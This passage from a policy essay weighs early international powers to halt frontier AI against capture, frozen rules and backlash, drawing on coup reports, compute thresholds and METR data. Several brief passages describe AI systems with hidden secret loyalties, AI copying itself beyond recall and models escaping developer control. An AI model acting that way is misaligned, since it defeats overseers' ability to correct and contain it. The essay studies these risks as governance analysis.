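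Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. This is a useful but narrow correction, because the study covers only written submissions, and a company with access to ministers may not need to cite research to influence them. The researchers note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. They also found, in an exploratory analysis, that businesses which cited their own research mostly cited papers that had not been peer reviewed.

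Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in the news instead. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common kinds were claims that regulation was excessive or would stifle innovation, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws. News reports are more likely to mention conflict than quiet cooperation, so the count can't show how common capture is. Arguing that a rule would slow innovation also isn't necessarily capture, especially when the argument is correct.

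Overall, this evidence gives more reason to fear that companies would weaken an early agency than that they would use it to shut out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, agrees that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It is more concerned that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies might press a regulator to protect their jobs or businesses from AI. An agency with authority only over dangerous frontier systems would be less useful to them than a general AI regulator.

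Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and lobbyists may behave differently around an international body. The usual comparison is with the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, and it is worrying because some governments have included people from the industry in their delegations. A company that failed to persuade an AI agency's staff could try to persuade a member government or help write its position.

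Companies can also warn of capture to avoid regulation altogether, as a forum post called *Reverse regulatory capture* describes. Wei and colleagues likewise question how sincere some corporate accusations of capture are. It therefore matters who makes the argument, although a self-interested company may still be right about the risk.

### Capture by governments

The governments that an agency is supposed to restrain could control it through its voting rules, its budget and the seats on its board. The IAEA's statute, for example, gives board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto sanctions to protect itself or an ally. All five have nuclear weapons, while the NPT forbids most other countries to acquire them. Rost therefore rates the system as strained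 on "non-domination", the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge and override it.

A comparable AI agency would probably give permanent seats to the United States and China, because they have the engineers and the chips, and neither is likely to join a body that could easily outvote it. A government that paid a large part of the budget could also threaten to withdraw its money if inspectors investigated too closely. None of this would require a company to lobby the agency, since a government that considers its leading developer a national asset may protect it without being asked.

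This creates a problem for the remedies. Bayer would give governments a veto over the basic ethical standards to make the organisation legitimate, and would give companies formal places in it so that they lobbied openly. The veto helps with consent because no state would have to accept a standard it had rejected, but it also lets a government block any standard that would hurt its own companies. Open membership has the same difficulty, since it also admits the states that most want the organisation to fail.

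Majority voting would reduce the power of any one government but might drive the leading AI states away. A compromise would require unanimous agreement on new rules but let independent inspectors apply existing ones without a vote. A powerful member could then block a stricter standard, but it could not stop an inspector from reporting that one of its laboratories had broken a standard the member had already accepted.

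### Power to halt a rival

Capture usually makes regulation less useful. The capture of an authority that could halt AI development might be worse, because the authority could help one government or company take power and keep it.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help someone seize a country. Anyone attempting this normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could replace those people might be loyal only to the leader. Developers could also hide secret loyalties in systems that other people used, or a few officials or executives might gain exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders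 of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that even established democracies would be at risk.

The report is about coups in general, but its third danger also applies to licensing. Suppose one government dominates an international agency, and the agency suspends all large training runs except those of a project it classes as essential for safety. After a year, the exempt developer may have systems that nobody else can match, and anyone who tries to catch up will be breaking international law. Without an agency, competitors could lawfully respond to a company that raced ahead.

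Capture could also be subtler and involve no exemption. Inspectors from a rival state could learn how a competitor trains its models, pass that information on, and delay an approval by asking for more documents. Each step would look like ordinary caution. A strong agency would aim to stop dangerous systems before they cause harm, so it would often have to act on evidence that outsiders could not easily check.

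Permanent entrenchment would be very difficult to correct, so it is among the most serious risks of granting powers early. But keeping the agency weak would not remove the risk, because heads of state and project leaders already have, or could soon have, the kind of access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Some safeguards that their report recommends, such as audits that search AI systems for secret loyalties, would require more oversight. However, the report also recommends that developers share frontier systems with several groups and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier, and both become harder if licensing leaves only one or two developers in business.

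The agency's design therefore matters more here than when it is created. An agency that inspects AI but builds none cannot create a superior system for itself. A halt that applies to every developer above the same threshold, including military projects and those of the leading states, gives nobody a lead. Under Belfield's division of work between national regulators and an international monitor, a government that gained control of the agency could interfere with its rivals' chip imports but could not directly order their laboratories to stop. National regulators might still favour one domestic developer over others. Governments would also resist a halt that covered military projects, but exempting them would leave open the most obvious route to a coup.

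### Waiting as a solution

These objections favour waiting only if an agency founded after a crisis would be more legitimate or harder to capture. It might be harder to capture, because the kind of capture Stigler described is easiest when the public pays little attention, and a disaster makes voters and journalists watch more closely.

But attention fades, as Birkland observed of earlier disasters, while lobbyists continue their work. Leaders in a hurry also rely on whoever can explain what went wrong, which will often be the developer. The White House meeting in August was private even though it followed several incidents in which AI models had apparently gone out of control. Emergencies concentrate authority as well. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to have formal crisis powers, with conditions for their use and democratic accountability settled beforehand, partly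 to avoid having to improvise.

The reply that bodies created during a crisis have the same weaknesses therefore mostly concerns timing. It undermines the claim that states can avoid capture by waiting, but it doesn't make an early agency more trustworthy. Someone who thinks no international body should ever be able to halt AI development could fully accept the reply without changing their mind.

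Another reply is that without a public authority, companies will go on making these decisions themselves. Its strength depends on how severe the capture would be. In their 2013 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguished weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulator. An inspection agency that overlooked half of all violations might still be worth having, but the reply fails for an agency that halted only the rivals of one country. It also fails if a captured agency gave false reassurance, because governments might relax their own checks on a model that inspectors had approved.

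### Safeguards

Carpenter and Moss argued that capture varies in degree and that institutions can limit it. This answers the objection more directly, provided the safeguards would work internationally.

Independent funding is one of the more practical safeguards against capture. States could pay by a fixed formula for several years at a time, or the agency could collect a small charge on advanced chips, so that no member could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding its contribution. A charge would make the agency's income depend on the growth of the industry it regulated, so fixed contributions look safer. The agency would also need enough money to employ its own engineers and run its own tests. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding researchers with money that does not come from AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based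 AI Policy* (2025) supports the second measure by noting that AI companies have close ties to academic research. An agency that consulted professors instead of companies might therefore still get advice that partly reflected the industry's views.

Other measures would make the agency's staff harder to capture. The agency could publish its meetings with companies, forbid inspectors to own shares in them and require former officials to wait before joining them. A long wait would discourage applicants, and few people have the skills, so a short wait with good pay might work better. Handing inspection to private firms would not prevent capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and let them compete for customers, but it concedes that these regulators might help AI companies cheat.

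Courts can restrain an agency that has abused its powers. Within a country, a company can usually ask a judge to overturn a regulator's order. International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so the treaty founding an AI agency would have to create a tribunal, or name an existing one, to hear such challenges. Courts outside an international organisation can sometimes still put pressure on it. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the measure that applied a UN asset freeze to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman who had been given no chance to answer the evidence against him. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson for such cases the following year.

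The Kadi case shows that states can add fair procedure to a strong international power after creating it. But the court took years to reach its decision, and a developer that wins an appeal after two years may no longer have a competitive product. Fast review would need judges with security clearance and technical advisers. The treaty could also make each halt expire after a few weeks unless a panel renewed it, so the agency would have to justify a long delay.

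Safeguards therefore protect only partly against capture by companies, and less well against capture by governments, because the governments with the most to gain from controlling the agency would have to agree to limits on themselves. Starting early could help if states did not yet know which of them would benefit most, but the leading states in frontier AI already have a good idea. The extra votes, hearings and appeals that guard against abuse can also make bad rules harder to change.

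## The objection that early rules would freeze mistakes and provoke backlash

An honest, independent AI agency could still enforce the wrong rules. Its founders would have to write them before frontier AI had caused a disaster, so they would be guessing which systems are dangerous and why. Some critics expect rules based on wrong guesses to stay in force long after the mistakes are known. Others expect the burden of badly aimed rules to turn governments and voters against all AI regulation.

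### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". A technology is easiest to control when it is new and few people depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to say what needs controlling. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

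*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by the time a technology's real harms are clear, people and institutions have adjusted to it, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct efforts to control it. With AI, those groups might include hospitals, software companies and armies that had come to rely on it.

The Collingridge dilemma supports both sides of the debate over early powers, although critics of those powers often cite it. Critics can point to the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on, and supporters to the difficulty of controlling the technology once those effects are clear. Collingridge advised decision-makers to stop trying to predict consequences and to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse or correct. By that standard, suspending a training run for six months is a fairly good decision, because the developer can restart the run and has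 lost only time and money. Founding a treaty organisation is a worse one, because such organisations are hard to redesign.

### How rules freeze

Rules outlast the reasons for them partly because changing them takes wide agreement. Treaty members usually have to consent to an amendment, and those who benefit from the old text can refuse.

The money companies spend on compliance also makes early rules harder to change. Suppose a treaty required a particular monitoring device on every advanced chip, and companies spent $5 billion fitting it. If engineers then invented a device that was harder to fool, the companies would resist paying twice, and the maker of the old device would lobby to keep it.

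One rule frozen into the NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India tested one in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. A majority of the members would have to approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's board. The members have never amended the treaty, and any amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

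But the fixed date may have been a good rule. A date that moved would have rewarded countries for building bombs, so the negotiators had a reason to make the date hard to change. An AI treaty that let states keep any model trained before a certain date would be riskier, because developers could rush to finish large training runs during the talks.

The permanent seats on the UN Security Council are harder to defend. The UN Charter gave them to five of the main Allied powers of the Second World War, and changing this requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five. Members have enlarged the Council only once, in 1965, when they added four temporary seats. India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have sought permanent seats for decades. The seats are a strong example of a mistake becoming frozen, but they give little support to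 waiting for a crisis before making rules, because governments wrote the Charter during the war.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It classed software that ranked job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not software that recommended films. This worked badly for general-purpose models, which can do both. The EU's member governments and Parliament therefore added a chapter on such models during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU published the final text in July 2024.

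The technical standards for the high-risk rules then came late. A company that follows these official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The two European bodies responsible for them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission had not yet even requested standards for general-purpose models.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them in June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built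 into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

So the Act was not strictly frozen, since the EU amended it within about eight months of the Commission proposing the changes. But the amendments mostly changed the timetable, which legislators may find easier to agree on than better rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

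The amendments did make some substantive changes, easing requirements for certain businesses and banning further AI practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The chapter on general-purpose models, the part closest to frontier AI, has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

The AI Act's strictness is also unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists ten packages since February 2025 that simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals and defence. This general campaign to cut regulation would probably have reached AI anyway, and the missing standards were a good practical reason for a delay.

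A worldwide treaty would probably be harder to correct than the AI Act, which the EU can amend by majority vote.

### Computing thresholds

The most popular rule for deciding which AI models need extra scrutiny could go out of date quickly. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations refers to the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, with each addition or multiplication counting as one operation. A common approximation for language models is:

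training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to train it.

Regulators like to measure training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, which training compute does not measure.

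Better algorithms weaken the link between computation and ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations after *t* years. At a threefold yearly improvement, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and 10<sup>24</sup> after four. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an equivalent example in chips, where a model that needed 10,000 of them in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

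The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from three to 60. Some evidence also suggests that the usual estimates exaggerate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a new type of neural network and a better balance between model size and data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both helped more as training runs grew, so a developer trying to stay under a threshold might gain less than the average suggests.

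Computation at the time of use creates another gap, because many models give better answers when they spend longer on a question. The philosopher Toby Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying this computation by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training computation by 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or roughly five. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies this to a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a user multiplied the computation per task by 10,000, the model might perform like one trained with almost 10<sup>27</sup> operations, because 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its actual training computation would still be a hundred times below a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

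Ord notes that many methods stop helping after a certain point, although developers are raising that point quickly. Running a model this way on many tasks would also take a lot of hardware, and Barnett suggests that the necessary clusters might already be monitored. Still, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposed any duty based on the computation used when a model runs.

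A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in February 2025, according to the data behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028.

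Fixing one of these problems would worsen the other. Raising the threshold would spare an agency from examining hundreds of models that were no longer unusual, but it would miss more of the small, efficient ones. Lowering it would catch more of those but require many more inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who therefore calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Others would keep thresholds as a first filter and then test what each model can do.

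Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, accepts that the threshold in such a regime would have to fall as algorithms improved. He adds that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some AI research. This is a problem for defenders of early powers, because a rule that at first covered a few giant data centres would have to become more intrusive to stay effective.

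A treaty could let the agency change the number, which would solve much of the problem of freezing mistakes. But states would have to delegate more authority, and lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing the agency. Negotiators will disagree about whether to fix the number in the treaty, depending on whether they worry more about lobbyists capturing the agency or about the number becoming outdated.

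### Do strong rules cause backlash?

The backlash objection is that strong rules provoke a reaction that leaves governance weaker than it would have been without them. A reaction that began before the rules existed, or that had another target, is not evidence for this causal claim.

California offers a comparison because state senator Scott Wiener proposed a strong bill and then a milder one. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train, according to the California State Assembly. It would have required developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophe and be able to switch off models they controlled, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. Many in Silicon Valley opposed it, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill,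 objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener, however, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law gives no one the power to order a developer to stop. It kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that Newsom had criticised, so the threshold was probably not the decisive objection.

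The strength of SB 1047 very likely contributed to its defeat. But California later passed a milder law, SB 53, and the argument over the first bill may have helped the second. Wiener rebuilt the proposal around the findings of an expert report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The milder law is also harder to update. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027, and an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust its scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version only requires a state department to recommend updates each year, and legislators can ignore them.

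Industry spending on elections looks more like backlash, but it began when no American authority could license or halt frontier AI development, which is a problem for the theory that strong rules provoke it. Leading the Future, a political group with backing from AI investors, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first named target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a frontier AI safety bill in New York that was not yet law. The companies and investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation, including fairly modest regulation, and could copy the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent on a similar scale in the 2024 elections. If a transparency bill is enough to attract such spending, keeping the rules weak may not prevent it, though stronger rules could attract more.

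The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws fits the theory better because it was an explicit response to regulation. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws in July 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*. In December Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge the state laws and authorised agencies to withhold federal money, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The following April the developer xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

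Yet the order singled out a Colorado law that protects people from discrimination by algorithms, which has nothing to do with halting frontier development. The order claims that the law will "force AI models to produce false results", according to Holland & Knight (2025). The administration also complained that companies faced different rules in different states. These objections concern the political content of the laws and the large number of them. A single international rule about catastrophic risk might avoid both, although the administration would have other reasons to object because it dislikes outside authority.

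The campaign has also been less effective than it sounds. The order did not itself cancel any state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. That month a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed to bar states from regulating the development of models for three years, but their draft would also have required large developers to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The fight over state laws was continuing at the end of November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) shows.

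Critics could also point to global health. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after Trump ordered the withdrawal. In July 2025 it had rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, saying they threatened American sovereignty.

But strong powers cannot have caused this reaction, because the WHO has hardly any. It cannot order a lockdown or force its way into a laboratory, and its recommendations under the amended rules are still not binding. Trump also first gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, four years before other countries adopted the amendments, and his complaints then were about the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and its relations with China. The episode supports a different worry, that governments may leave a weak institution because of powers they imagine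 it has or might acquire. It also counts against the expectation that a crisis will make states more cooperative, since Trump first moved to leave during a pandemic.

Polls show little sign of a public backlash against AI regulation. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll from September found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But respondents did not have to choose between an international inspectorate and cheaper software, and support might fall once people felt the costs. So far, resistance has come mainly from companies, investors and officials, who can defeat a treaty even when most voters want one.

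### Rules made in a crisis freeze too

Defenders of early powers reply that waiting for a crisis would not produce more flexible rules. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during the world wars and the Great Depression and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without those crises. He called this a ratchet effect. New agencies acquire staff and beneficiaries who defend them, and the public gets used to powers it once accepted only as emergency measures.

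One example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Congress had set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to justify collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. Congress ended that practice only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it.

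An AI crisis could produce similar haste. If the first crisis were a huge cyberattack, governments might build an inspection system around hacking and neglect models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They would know more than they do today, but mostly about cyberattacks.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is a harder case to judge. Part of a reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, many of them in plants already half built. The agency did not approve the construction of another reactor until 2012.

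The rules made in a panic after the Three Mile Island accident probably made things worse for the American nuclear industry, but it was already in trouble. Blaming the rules alone has the same weakness as the simple story about backlash. Before the accident, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, borrowing had become expensive, and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

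Some of them were also good rules that nobody had thought to impose earlier. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, and they cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. Investigators could work this out because the operators survived to answer questions and the damaged reactor was still there to examine.

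## The view that waiting for a catastrophe is untenable

The American nuclear industry could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident did limited damage. Many people who want strong powers over AI before a crisis fear that the worst AI accident would leave nobody able to learn from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions usually improve by trial and error. Something goes wrong, people investigate it, and they change the rules.
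2. An irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, allows no second trial.
3. Advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe without first causing a smaller one that prompted governments to act.
4. Powers adequate to prevent the catastrophe must therefore exist beforehand.

The second premise is true by definition, and few people would dispute the first. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give one reason to believe it. They expect the hardest problems in controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that humans could not recover from a failure. Accidents with weaker systems might then reveal little about the dangerous ones. Whether a useful warning would come first is an empirical question, and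 the premise is only that it might not.

The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions, that international powers would reduce the risk and that they would not create a worse one. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion because they expect a rival government to capture the agency. The word "might" is also too weak, since it covers a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, which would hardly justify a worldwide inspectorate. How likely a disaster must be to justify these powers depends on the expected harm from granting them needlessly and from withholding them when they are needed.

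### Bostrom and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this reasoning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents because these happened many times. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so governments would have to anticipate the threat and pay for prevention.

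Bostrom also thought that respect for national sovereignty was no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. This moral claim about what states owe each other leaves open who decides whether a risk is major, and why a state that disagrees should accept the decision.

Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people can act only on the evidence they have. An AI agency that followed this principle would sometimes halt training runs that were in fact safe.

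Bostrom returned to the subject in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might not manage to ban the materials at first. After explosions in a few cities, they could probably find the political will to try, but by then the knowledge would have spread and pieces of glass would be everywhere. In this scenario, the shock changes what governments want, as the theory of policy windows predicts, but it comes too late for the controls to work well.

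Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He describes the present world as one where states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks the only general protection against some inventions would be real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps set up before they appear. Such surveillance would go far beyond inspecting data centres, and it would alarm anyone worried about captured institutions.

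Toby Ord developed the argument in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at about one in ten over the next century. This was a personal judgement, and Ord explained that nobody can do much better because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. He also recognised that an institution that prevented such a catastrophe might never be able to prove it had done so.

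Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. The irreversibility argument therefore also supports some caution about creating a world authority, since one government might capture it permanently. Anyone who relies on the argument has reason to insist on limits to the authority's power.

### Speed, scale and irreversibility

Institutions that grow after crises could fail to cope with AI for three different reasons.

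Governments may learn from a first catastrophe but respond too slowly to prevent a worse one. If an AI system shut down a country's electricity grid and governments spent a year negotiating inspections, developers could release several generations of more capable systems in that time. One of those systems could cause greater harm before inspections began.

A disaster could damage the institutions that would have to respond to it. Bostrom considers civilisation devastated by any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, but surviving governments would be trying to feed people and keep order, and might have neither the staff nor the trust in each other to build an inspectorate.

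A mistake with AI can become irreversible without happening quickly or causing immediate damage. If an AI system copied itself to computers in dozens of countries and nobody could find all the copies, humans might already have lost the ability to correct the mistake, even though no one had died and every government was working normally.

These problems need different remedies. Faster procedures and treaties drafted in advance would help with speed, while vaccine stockpiles and backup systems would help with scale. Only prevention helps with an irreversible loss. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and they describe harm as irreversible only when discussing systems able to disempower humans permanently. By that standard, the four-step argument does not cover many commonly discussed AI disasters. Early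 powers to prevent a cyberattack may still be worth having, but the case for them has to rest on speed or scale.

### Loss of influence without a disaster

Some researchers think humans could lose control without any event that governments would recognise as a crisis. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers. If AI takes over most of these roles, the people who filled them lose bargaining power, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

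A government might collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies. It would then have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. Companies that relied on AI could use their wealth to influence the law, which could speed up the replacement of workers. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it, since a firm that kept slower human managers could lose its customers. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for outcomes of this general kind, in which civilisation develops in a direction that gradually but irrevocably destroys what people value.

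A slow decline in human influence would be a problem for the view that states will act after a shock, because it would have no definite time and place and so would not be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Governments would have to react to indicators instead, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. They might do so, since gradual change allows time to notice, but they would then face Collingridge's dilemma.

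This argument also poses a problem for supporters of strong powers over AI development. Inspectors could find every model safe while society still came to depend on AI in a way that left people with little say. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence and strengthening it, but they admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping its decline. A ban on more capable models would slow the decline, but an agency that only tested models for dangerous abilities would probably miss it.

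### How far AI could advance during a negotiation

The problem of speed is the easiest to put into numbers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, growth over *m* months would be:

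growth = 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>

Even unusually fast treaty negotiations can take months. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took five months to adopt conventions on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and giving assistance. States signed the Mine Ban Treaty fourteen months after Canada called for a ban in October 1996, and it took legal effect later.

| Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
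|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to adoption of the two conventions | 5 | 2.6-fold |
| Call for a mine ban to signing | 14 | 15-fold |
| Call for a mine ban to entry into force | 29 | More than 250-fold |

Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A 2.6-fold increase would raise that to about 70 hours, and a 15-fold increase to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The last row of the table is much more speculative because it assumes the trend holds for over two years. Neither negotiation produced anything like a licensing agency, so a treaty with strong powers over AI would probably take longer.

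The doubling rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent error either way would put the fourteen-month figure between about 12-fold and 20-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because they could be 2.3 times too long or too short if there is a systematic error in the human times.

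A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new employee or contractor who does not know the project. Models do worse on messier work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

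Fifteen-fold growth in time horizon is better understood as almost four equal steps up in difficulty than as fifteen-fold growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for an AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises by a similar amount each time the time people take doubles, and fifteen-fold growth is almost four doublings.

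*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. When a model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening.

These numbers do not measure danger. A regulator cannot infer from a model's time horizon whether it would try to escape, what systems it can reach or how well its developer guards it. A model with a short horizon could help a terrorist with one crucial step, and a model with a long horizon could be quite safe. Time horizon is still relevant because some of the worst possibilities, including a long hacking campaign or an escape from a developer's control, involve many steps in a row. The arithmetic mainly shows that negotiators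 who started after an accident would be writing rules for models quite different from the one that caused it. Rigid rules written before an accident would go out of date just as quickly.

### How far the advocates differ

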